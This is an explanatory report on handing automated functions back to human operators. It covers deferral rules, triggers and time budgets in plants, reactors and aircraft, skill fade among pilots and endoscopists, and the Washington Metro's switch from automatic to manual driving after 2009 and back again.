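In one of their tests, a program labelled images or passed them to a simulated person whose accuracy changed over time as a real annotator's did. Taking these changes into account raised the pair's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. When the team replayed the annotator's actual answers, the gain was similar, at 3.8 percentage points. It was smaller for two other annotators.

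Tiredness can reverse the decision in the bus example too. If a tired driver's chance of error in fog rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the driver's total becomes 0.059, and the machine should keep control. But a program that follows this rule gives people less to do whenever it rates them as unreliable. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight when the program is the one making errors, and they want experts to be able to override it. They also point out that a program that rarely defers cannot detect when the person has recovered, because it receives the person's results only on deferred cases.

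An organisation may want only a person's opinion, for example when it adds an approval step. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the opinion is worth exactly the expected loss from keeping the machine's choice after hearing it. So however much the person knows, their opinion is worth nothing if it could not change the action.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with five radiologists and five medical conditions. They looked at the tenth of cases in which the model and the radiologist disagreed most. When correctly finding a condition and correctly ruling it out were equally valuable, the system acted on a finding if its probability was above 1/2, and the radiologist's reading had no estimated value in 11% of these cases. They then made correctly ruling out a condition five times as valuable, which raised the threshold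 to 5/6. The same readings then had no estimated value in 97% of these cases, because they almost never raised the probability that far. A manager who sends the most disputed cases to a reviewer may therefore be wasting the reviewer's time.

A system can abstain without handing the case to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) covers systems that instead fall back on a default ranking or take no automated action. The comparison is the same, but it uses the default's chance of error instead of the person's.

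### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

All these rules need an estimate of how likely the machine is to be right. The easiest estimate to get is the machine's own confidence, but it is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. A typical classifier divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed set of answers. It does this even when the input is unlike anything in its training data, so one of those answers may still get nearly all of the probability.

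Suppose the bus's software has a 5% chance of a harmful error in fog but estimates it at 1.9%. Because that estimate is below the prepared driver's total of 2.98%, the bus keeps control when it should hand back. The same degree of overconfidence would not matter in clear weather, where the bus should keep control anyway. The estimate is most likely to be wrong in conditions like fog, where the decision depends on it.

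If these probabilities are correct, Chow's results let an engineer work out a program's error rate from its rejections alone, without checking any answers. Later researchers found that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes can work better. Shah and colleagues tested how such errors affect their own method, using simulated decisions with two possible outcomes. They distorted the model's probabilities enough to turn 50% into 73%. In one set of simulations, the method then indicated that human review had value in about half of the cases where it had none.

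A trigger for handing back a function should use evidence from outside the model's own judgement, such as a visibility sensor or a separate check on whether the incoming data resemble the training data. The person's error rate needs the same scrutiny, because a driver's record in clear weather is a poor guide to how they will drive in fog, especially if the machine has done most of the driving.

### Triggers, authority and the return to automation

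Chemical plants are a useful place to work out the details, because AI already controls some of their equipment. In a 35-day field test by the companies Yokogawa and JSR, an AI system trained by trial and error ran part of a plant by itself, while separate safety systems stood ready to shut the equipment down. One proposal for such plants uses three kinds of trigger. Each has a weakness:

| Trigger | Examples | Weakness |
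|---|---|---|
| The AI's health | Lost or corrupted sensor data, unfamiliar patterns, settings that swing back and forth after the AI changes them | Misses faults that leave the data looking normal |
| Approach to a safety limit | Pressure or temperature close to the point of automatic shutdown, a confirmed leak | May leave the operator little time |
| Human judgement | Advice that conflicts with what operators see, suspected tampering | People may step in too often or too late |

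If any of these conditions holds, the plant puts the AI into advisory mode or switches it off.

Engineers can reduce the weakness of safety-limit triggers by setting them early. An NRC notice describes a reactor whose emergency cooling system first draws water from a tank and must switch to another source before the tank runs out. Valves move automatically, but operators must also perform more than ten actions by hand. The plant's engineers set the low-level alarm to sound while operators still had a certain amount of time left. However, an earlier alarm is more likely to start an unnecessary hand-back.

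A trigger based on human judgement can catch problems that nobody thought to measure, but it depends on people's motives. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase et al., 2025) reviews a laboratory experiment in which the automation was far better than the people working with it. The participants felt they were contributing too little. This feeling may lead people to intervene more often than necessary, which does more harm the better the automation is.

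Control can also shift gradually. A scheme by Huang and colleagues limits a car's automation as the measured risk rises. In their collision score, the gap to the vehicle behind in the next lane has a weight of 80% during a lane change and far less when the car stays in its lane. A trigger designed for one task may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same vehicle.

Someone also needs the authority to act on a trigger. In the chemical plant proposal, the operator at the console can declare an emergency and take over without waiting for a distant AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and whether to shut the plant down. Security staff investigate the fault but cannot veto an urgent safety decision. Letting the operator act first saves time, which matters most when the plant is already close to a limit.

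The Washington Metro likewise lets its operators take over without permission. That may be reasonable for a train, where a needless takeover does little harm, but it would be a poor rule for the shuttle bus, where a needless hand-back does more harm than a correct one prevents.

Returning control to the machine should require more than the trigger clearing, because each hand-back brings a new chance of failure. If the bus drives through patchy fog and hands over five times, with $h$ at 0.02 each time, the chance that at least one hand-back fails is almost 10%. It would be safer for the driver to keep control until the fog has been gone for some time.

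After a fault in the AI itself, the chemical plant proposal requires a delay, and engineers must also find the cause, check the data and models, and formally approve the change. The AI then returns in advisory mode while operators run the equipment and compare its recommendations with their own decisions. The supervisor might keep the AI off for 24 to 72 hours, which assumes that staff can still manage without it for that long. The proposal has been tested only in an imagined exercise, so there is no evidence yet on how often it would be triggered falsely or how quickly operators would regain control.

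### Time available and time needed

A hand-back fails if the person needs more time than the situation allows. Most of $h$ may come from the slowest takeovers, so the average takeover time is a poor guide to it. Suppose 2% of operators need more than 20 minutes to take over a process, and 10% need more than 10 minutes. Then $h$ is at least 0.02 with a time budget of 20 minutes and at least 0.10 with a budget of 10 minutes. In the fog example, an $h$ of 0.10 was enough to reverse the decision.

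Nuclear regulators have the most developed rules on this question. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) to judge whether a plant may rely on its operators. Safety systems should start automatically for faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. They should also have enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to work for about 30 minutes without help. After that, a plant may rely on its operators if it can show that they have time to detect the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out. Engineers calculate the time available by modelling the fault, and find the time needed by analysing the task, simulating it or watching people do it.

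Regulators differ on when to start counting the time an operator has to act. ONR counts from when the operator becomes aware of the need to act, while the association of Western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that started the problem. An operator who gets a late alarm therefore has less time under the European rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives example minimums of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

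The 30 minutes are a cautious design assumption, not a measurement of how long people take. The figure reflects the complexity of reactors, whose faults can be hard to diagnose, so ONR lets operators of simpler facilities argue for a different one. When engineers calculate the overall probability of an accident, ONR expects them to use realistic estimates of response time instead of the fixed period. Even at a reactor, the European regulators allow a plant to rely on earlier human action if it can justify this and crews regularly practise the written procedure in a full simulator.

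American regulators likewise want proof that a person can do the job in time. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) calls for a review of the operators' tasks, timing and workload when a manual action replaces an automatic one, if the change could significantly affect safety. For manual actions during a fire, the NRC wants plants to time people carrying out the steps, as far as possible. A company planning a reversion could also stage the takeover and time it, including the slowest attempts.

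Having enough time does not help a person who lacks reliable information. Harel describes the crash of Aeroperú Flight 603 in 1996, after maintenance staff left tape over the sensors that supply altitude and airspeed readings. Flying at night over the sea, the pilots received false readings and contradictory alarms. They asked air traffic controllers for help, but the altitude on the controllers' screens came from the aircraft's faulty system. The flight lasted 29 minutes, about as long as the nuclear rule allows, and all 70 people on board died.

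### Emergencies in which the machine should decide

When there are only a few seconds to act, the comparison can favour giving the machine more authority. Harel argues that automation should support people's decisions in most emergencies and override them only when an accident is imminent and immediate action is necessary. Harel's example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighter jets in 2014.

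The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, and for an unconscious pilot $h$ is 1, so almost any automatic action is better than a hand-back. The system waits until the last moment because a needless pull-up could be dangerous in combat or close to other aircraft. Its designers therefore also had to limit false triggers, which in this case take control away from a person, and they let the pilot override the system.

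In airliners, by contrast, a collision-avoidance system chooses the manoeuvre but the pilots usually fly it. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate by radio, advised the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended. They collided less than a minute after the controller's instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

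The controller was working alone and did not know what the systems had advised. The automated advice was based on newer information and was designed to send the aircraft in opposite directions, but it was reliable only if both crews followed it. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow such advice even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. In practice, the pilots still fly the aircraft under this rule, but the automated advice mostly determines the decision, even though the arrangement looks like level 4 on the ten-level scale, where the computer suggests and the person decides.

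These cases show that high risk alone is not a reason to hand control to a person. The basic comparison leads to the same conclusion, because the cost of an accident, $L$, multiplies both sides and doesn't change which choice is safer. Suppose a crash in fog costs $1 million. Handing control to the prepared driver saves $20,200 on average, while handing it to the unprepared driver adds $59,000. If a crash costs $10 million, both figures are ten times as large, but handing control to the unprepared driver is still the wrong choice.

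Srivastava and Sah appear to reach the opposite conclusion, since in their model the best level of automation falls as the potential loss rises. But their model leaves out the errors and delays that a person can add, which matter a great deal for an aircraft seconds from the ground. A larger potential loss justifies spending more on a human driver only if the driver is safer, and it also justifies spending more to lower $h$, for example through training or earlier warnings.

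## How do people keep the ability to do work that machines now do?

People keep the ability to do automated work mainly by continuing to do some of it, on the job or in training. Every return to human control depends on this ability, yet it can shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. Experienced staff retire, and their replacements learn the job with the machine running. Managers rewrite procedures around the machine's output and stop paying for tools that nobody uses. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation removes the ordinary work that prepares operators for abnormal conditions. As long as the machine works well, the loss does not show in the organisation's results.

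### Which skills fade first

Some skills fade much faster than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

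Airline pilots fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, and their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Flying towards the airport without the autopilot or the display that shows which control inputs to make, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. Yet only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way.

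The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Almost all could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. All 16 had learned to navigate this way, but none still practised it.

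The team also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not check other instruments or work out the cause. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots got close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

These results matter for reversion because a pilot who takes over from failed automation has to know where the aircraft is and what has gone wrong. An airline that checked only whether its pilots could fly smoothly by hand would overestimate how well they could take over.

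Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, however, and had no comparison group that still navigated by hand. Pilots may therefore have made some of the same errors before they used automation. The pilots whose minds wandered most during the session made the most navigation errors, which fits the idea that skills last longer in pilots who follow what the automation is doing. But mind-wandering could also have caused those errors during the session, without any loss of skill.

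### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after their four centres in Poland introduced it in late 2021. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. Once the centres had the AI, the date of the examination determined whether it was on or off, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

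This study was observational. The researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried more. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

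Chance may also have contributed. The largest fall, 12.1 percentage points, was at the centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7%. A centre with an unusually good quarter often does worse in the next one, whatever equipment it uses.

Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have searched less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

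Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused when they work without them. In a reversion, a doctor who has only stopped concentrating may recover as soon as the AI is permanently removed, but one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

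| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial cannot rule out a small decline among the experienced doctors, and some of the inexperienced ones did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. It also had no group of doctors who never used AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no decline in how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI over three years at one centre in Japan. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

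Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall differently in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study and sharing its title. They argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when AI takes over one part. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors say their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

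### Why a better checker can weaken the reserve

An organisation might also let its reserve shrink on purpose. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how this could happen with a mathematical model in which trained staff and an automated checker look for errors, for example in changes to software. The model has three sources of evidence, and if they are independent, their contributions add up:

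$$d'^2 = B + K + C$$

Here $B$ is what people could notice without special training, $K$ is the skill of the trained staff and $C$ is the contribution of the checker. The quantity $d'$ is a standard measure of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, the share of errors it catches is

$$\text{detection} = \Phi(d' - 1.645)$$

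where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1.

The share cannot exceed 1, so extra skill adds little when detection is already high. In the main example, $B$ is 0.25. With a weak checker ($C = 2.25$), raising the staff's skill from 0 to 1 increases detection from 47% to 59%. With a strong checker ($C = 16$), the same improvement increases it from 99.1% to 99.4%. The training costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the strong checker has much less reason to pay for it.

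Gan and Gan then let each organisation choose the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including the harm from missed errors. Skill declines by 15% per period unless practice or training renews it, and the checker is out of action a fifth of the time. After the checker has worked for a long time, the organisations end up here:

| Checker | Staff skill ($K$) | Detection with checker | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
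|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker stops all routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, $C$ drops to zero and the staff catch barely a fifth of the errors. The organisation starts rebuilding its skill at once and nearly catches up after ten periods, but the errors missed in the meantime have already caused harm.

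This organisation suffers the full consequences of every error it misses, and in the long run it misses fewer errors than the one with the weak checker (8.8% compared with 15.0%), so it is not being careless. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error could do during an interruption. If missed errors are more harmful at those times, the lower long-run rate may not make up for them.

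The numbers are illustrative, and no one has yet measured the whole mechanism in a real organisation. The model also assumes that staff and checker provide independent evidence. Shi and colleagues found that people and AI models tend to be wrong on the same questions, in which case the formula would overstate how many errors the two catch together. If the organisation tolerates almost no false alarms and has a weak checker, improving the checker can even make training more worthwhile. Gan and Gan propose testing the mechanism with an experiment in which teams receive a checker in random order and researchers regularly test every team without it.

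### How large a reserve has to be

An organisation that plans to retrain its staff after a failure still has to get through the time before the training takes effect. Suppose that it needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period and has to wait four periods for new training to count. If it starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, so it meets the requirement only at the start. To have enough skill in the last period before the training counts, it must start with

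$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

From there, its skill falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1. The general formula is

$$K_{start} = \frac{K_{required}}{q^{\,L-1}}$$

where $q$ is the share of skill that survives each period and $L$ is the number of periods before new training counts. Slow training is expensive under this formula. If training took eight periods instead of four, the organisation would have to start with about 2.09, more than twice what it needs.

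The same arithmetic applies to staff numbers. If a plant needs 20 people who can run it by hand, loses 10% of them each quarter and takes four quarters to train new ones, it should have 28 when the machine fails. If it had only 20, it would be down to about 15 before the first trainees were ready.

People need to keep less skill in reserve if new people are already being trained, if the interruption is short, or if working by hand keeps them in practice, as it probably would if the function stayed under human control. But a hand-back that lasts seconds leaves no time to rebuild skill, so the person must already have all of it.

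An organisation whose staff have too little skill when the checker fails can still catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. In the example with the strong checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors caught at the moment of failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, but staff also hold up four times as much sound work.

### Rules that require practice

Gan and Gan describe how US regulators require some workers to stay in practice. A licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and regularly practise handling abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type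 of aircraft within the past 90 days.

The reactor rules are the better model for a manual reserve because they combine regular work with a test of whether the person can still do it. Three take-offs and landings let a pilot practise handling the aircraft, but may do little for the navigation and diagnosis that gave the 747 pilots the most trouble. The content of the practice also matters. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when Casner and colleagues introduced faults. The training may have covered only a few familiar failures.

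A practice policy also needs someone to check whether people follow it. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so and had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient without it. This mattered because a 2016 simulator study of 126 airline pilots found that recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total experience was. An airline therefore cannot assume that its most senior pilots are the best able to take over from automation.

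### Testing whether a fallback is real

Many organisations name human staff as the backup for an AI system without checking whether those staff could do the work. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on financial firms, Shelby (2026) argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Shelby calls a human fallback fictional unless the firm employs enough people, they can still work without the AI, and they rehearse doing so.

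One of the paper's examples is a firm that uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. The firm can do without the assistant as long as its contact centre has enough trained staff to handle all the calls. But the assistant leaves those staff with less to do, so managers will be tempted to cut staff. Each cut may look sensible, and the written plan will still name the contact centre as the backup after it has become too small to handle all the calls.

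The chemical plant proposal described earlier includes three ways to find out whether a fallback is real:

| Test | What the plant has to show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours without AI | Staff can run the plant for three days, under stress, within agreed error limits | Whether they could continue for months |
| Time to safe manual control | Staff can stabilise the equipment without AI within a set time, such as 30 minutes | Errors that build up later |
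| Drills with the AI switched off | Ordinary crews can carry out the switch and the work that follows | How people react when the failure is a surprise |

The 72-hour test reveals problems that a short drill would not, such as a night shift on which nobody has ever run the equipment without AI. However, the proposal gives no evidence that 72 hours is the right length. A plant might get through three days by cancelling leave and paying overtime, but it could not do that for years under a standing reversion. A better test would last as long as the longest outage the plant claims it can handle.

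The plant can directly compare the time it takes to reach safe manual control with the time budget. It should keep the automatic shutdown equipment active during these tests so that a failed drill does not cause an accident. It should also test whichever crew is on shift, because a hand-picked team with every engineer on call would make the reserve look larger than it is.

To test how well staff check work, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among sound cases and asking staff to find them with and without the checker. The test must also count false alarms, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error. It needs many cases too. With 100 faulty and 100 sound ones, an organisation could tell that its staff fall far short of a 90% detection target, but not that they are slightly worse than last time. To see a gradual decline, it would have to combine results from many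 people or compare tests further apart in time.

### After the machine is gone

People who have lost a skill do not regain it when the machine that took over the work is switched off. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for the effects that remain after an organisation withdraws an AI system. One of them is "capability debris", the loss of human judgment and expertise. To detect it, Frimpong proposes asking whether staff could do the original task competently today without the system.

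Besides losing skill, staff may still follow a workflow that requires a score from the system, or rely on records that contain its mistakes. For instance, a benefits office that withdraws a faulty fraud detector might return every decision to its caseworkers but leave the old risk labels in the files, so the detector's errors would still affect their decisions. Before a standing reversion, an organisation needs to check its procedures and data as well as its staff's skills.

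The argument that skill does not return by itself is plausible, but Frimpong has little direct evidence for it. One of the paper's two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool learned to favour men. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on Amazon's recruiters is an inference, because nobody has published an account of how they worked afterwards. The other case, a Dutch system that wrongly flagged families for benefit fraud, has a detailed public record, but that record documents harm to families and loss of trust, not loss of skill among officials.

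The Norwegian trial is a counterexample, at least for short exposure, since experienced doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before. But they had kept doing colonoscopies throughout, and the AI had helped with only one part of the task. An organisation that handed over a whole function ten years ago and has lost the people who used to perform it is in a much worse position, because it may have to train new staff with few people left to teach them.

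### What upkeep costs

Keeping a reserve means paying people to do work that a machine could do faster or more cheaply. In the model, Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors if the checker fails. With the weak and medium checkers, this costs nothing extra, because the organisation already keeps that much skill. With the strong checker, it raises total costs by about 15%, but they are still less than half of those with the weak checker. In this example, the reserve therefore uses up only a small part of the savings from better automation.

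The organisation may still be unwilling to pay if other people suffer most of the harm from its errors. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, so it catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. This is an argument for regulators to set a minimum, as they do for reactor operators, or to make organisations pay for more of the damage.

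In *Staying on Top of Automation*, Daeunert (2024), a former safety manager of Frankfurt airport's control tower, recommends that operators regularly work without their automated aids, but warns that cost cutting tends to reduce the opportunities for training. Daeunert adds that people who have never worked without an aid may sense that its advice is wrong but not know what else to do.

Practising on real work can also harm the people it serves. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off, and track doctors' results with and without it separately. In the Norwegian trial, AI made no significant difference to how often experienced doctors found polyps, so practising without it would probably do their patients little harm. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in more patients when they used AI, so practising without it could leave some patients'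 polyps undetected. Practising in a simulator avoids this risk, and van de Sande and colleagues would allow it as AI-off practice, but an organisation has to check that the skills carry over to real cases.

Gan and Gan conclude that the human reserve for an automated function can be small, or even zero, if a second, independent checker can take over or if the organisation can safely delay or stop the work. A firm that can suspend software updates until its checker is working again may need few people who can check them unaided. A hospital cannot postpone emergency care, so it has a stronger reason to pay for regular practice.

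## What happened when functions were handed back?

Handing functions back to people has had mixed results. In the best-documented cases, people often took back something other than the part that had failed, or the machine still had enough control to act. The Washington Metro has the fullest record, because its trains switched from automatic to manual driving and back again while officials counted the errors.

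### The Washington Metro after 2009

On 22 June 2009 a Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collision to the equipment that detects trains. Metro's track is divided into electrically separate sections, each with a circuit that sends a coded signal through the rails. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the system registers the section as occupied. The system then gives every train a speed limit that keeps it clear of the train ahead.

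At Fort Totten, a faulty circuit was producing a stray signal that resembled the real one, so the system registered the section as empty even when a train was on it. The circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days. An undetected train gets a speed limit of zero and brakes, but a fast one has enough momentum to roll into the next section, where it is detected again. On 22 June, a train entered at about 25 mph, although its limit was 45, and stopped in the faulty section. Because the system could not detect it, the next train was commanded to accelerate to 55 mph. The driver of that train braked when the stationary train came into view, but too late to avoid hitting it.

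Metro then had drivers run every train by hand until it could be sure of the train control system. This returned accelerating, braking and stopping at stations to the drivers. It did not return the job of keeping trains apart, which depends on the mode a train is running in:

| Mode | Who accelerates and brakes | What keeps trains apart |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Computer | Speed limits based on the track circuits |
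| Manual with speed protection | Driver | The same speed limits |
| Stop and proceed | Driver, at no more than 15 mph | A controller's assurance that the track ahead is clear |
| Protection switched off | Driver, with no automatic braking | A controller's assurance, and normally a 15 mph limit that the driver has to observe |

The 2009 order moved trains from automatic mode to manual with speed protection, and both modes rely on the same track circuits. The NTSB concluded that the faulty circuit failed to detect trains in either mode. The driver of the stationary train was already driving by hand, against Metro's rules, because he did not trust the computer to stop in the right place at stations. His train stopped inside the faulty section because he had approached it slowly, although congestion could have slowed an automatic train too.

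The function handed back was therefore not the one that had failed. Manual driving may still have given some protection, since a driver can go slower than the limit and watch the track. But a driver who took that curve at the permitted 55 mph would probably also have seen the stationary train too late.

Engineers were responsible for repairing the failed function. They began checking twice a day for track sections that had stopped detecting a train. They also tested the circuits and found the same kind of stray signal in both the transmitter and the receiver of 82 circuits, and eight of those needed correcting. The NTSB wanted Metro to remove every module of that generation.

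Metro had ordered manual driving for an indefinite period, and it lasted more than 15 years. In March 2024 a driver broke the order by running an out-of-service train automatically through seven stations, according to WMSC, Metro's safety regulator. Automatic operation returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, to the Green and Yellow Lines on 23 May 2025 and to the other three lines on 15 June (Vantuono, 2025, *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*). Metro says automatic operation has cut eight minutes from an end-to-end trip on the Red Line (Mass Transit, *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system*).

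### Red signals and missed platforms

Metro also argued that automation was safer. Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* reports that when WMSC blocked the expansion of automation beyond the Red Line, Metro replied that automated trains had never run a red signal, while human drivers had done so three times.

That comparison favours the computer, because drivers handle the situations in which Metro cannot use automation. WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns* (2025) sorts the 42 overruns since January 2021 by whether automatic operation could have prevented them:

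| Where the overrun happened | Number | Preventable by automatic operation? |
|---|---|---|
| In a rail yard, or involving a maintenance vehicle | 23 | No |
| On the main line, in a situation that rules out automatic operation | 13 | No |
| On the main line, in other situations | 6 | Yes |

Six overruns in a little over four years is fewer than 1.5 a year. A benefit that small would be hard to see in the annual totals, which were 9 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. For 2025, the WMSC's annual report (2026) gives 11, while WMSC inspectors count 12.

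The figures since then are worse. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counts 11 red-signal overruns in the first half of 2026, with automation back on every line. WMSC calls this a statistically higher rate than in 2025, but if the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about one time in nine. The figures therefore don't establish that automation made overruns more common, and there is even less basis for concluding that it made them rare.

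Trains overran stations less often when drivers ran most of them by hand. In a station overrun, a train stops too far along, with part of it beyond the platform. Passengers may then be unable to get out in an emergency, and the train may hit people working on the track. There were 538 overruns between 1 January and 29 October 2025, when most trains ran automatically, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024, when most were driven manually, according to WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025). WMSC's other documents give different totals, including 155 by 1 October 2024 and 1,904 for the whole of 2025, but they all show a large increase.

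Metro presents the same record more favourably. WMATA's *ATO Update* (2025) says that by 3 June, 99.98% of 1,158,288 automatic stops on the Red Line had been at the right marker. That means roughly 230 misses, or two in every 10,000 stops. In 2023, drivers working by hand had 144 overruns on the entire network. The Red Line alone now makes about 2.5 million stops a year. If the entire network had made only that many, the drivers' rate would have been about 0.6 overruns in 10,000 stops. Their actual rate must have been lower, because the network makes far more stops than one line.

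A WMSC engineer concluded that the automatic system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", and said that about 38% of the overruns were by three or more cars. WMSC also lists driver performance and trackside equipment among the possible causes, so the automatic system may not have caused all the overruns.

Metro has reduced overruns but not eliminated them. The Green and Yellow Lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days of automatic operation, compared with 40 on the Red Line, according to WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). Overruns increased again when the remaining lines switched to automatic operation. In November 2025, engineers tested new software on two trains overnight. A train stopped with an error on the way into McPherson Square station, and its driver had to restart it before it continued to the marker at about 5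 mph. On the way back, a train stopped short at the same station.

After the Fort Totten collision in 2009, Metro took driving away from a computer because of a fault in train detection. In 2024 it began giving driving back to a computer that was worse than people at avoiding station overruns. Considering accelerating, obeying signals and stopping at platforms separately would have made both decisions easier to judge.

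### When the speed signal disappears

Drivers still take over in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025). They also drive in rail yards and through junctions where a signal has failed. The rest of the time they operate the doors, make announcements and watch the track, as WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines* (2025) explains.

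The riskiest hand-backs happen when a train loses its speed limits altogether. The driver may then have to use stop-and-proceed mode or switch off the automatic protection, which Metro's rulebook allows only as a last resort. Before a train moves with its protection off, the controller must keep other trains out of the section ahead. Passengers must get off, and the driver must stay below 15 mph unless the controller authorises a higher speed.

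WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) describes how quickly controllers can drop these precautions. On the evening of 18 February 2026, four trains lost their speed limits one after another at Capitol South station. The controller had passengers leave the first train and limited it to 15 mph, but over the next half hour let the other three go with their protection off, without emptying them or restricting their speed. All four had a clear section ahead. Two days later, another train ran a red signal near West Falls Church with its protection off, and investigators listed its speed of more than 15 mph as a contributing factor.

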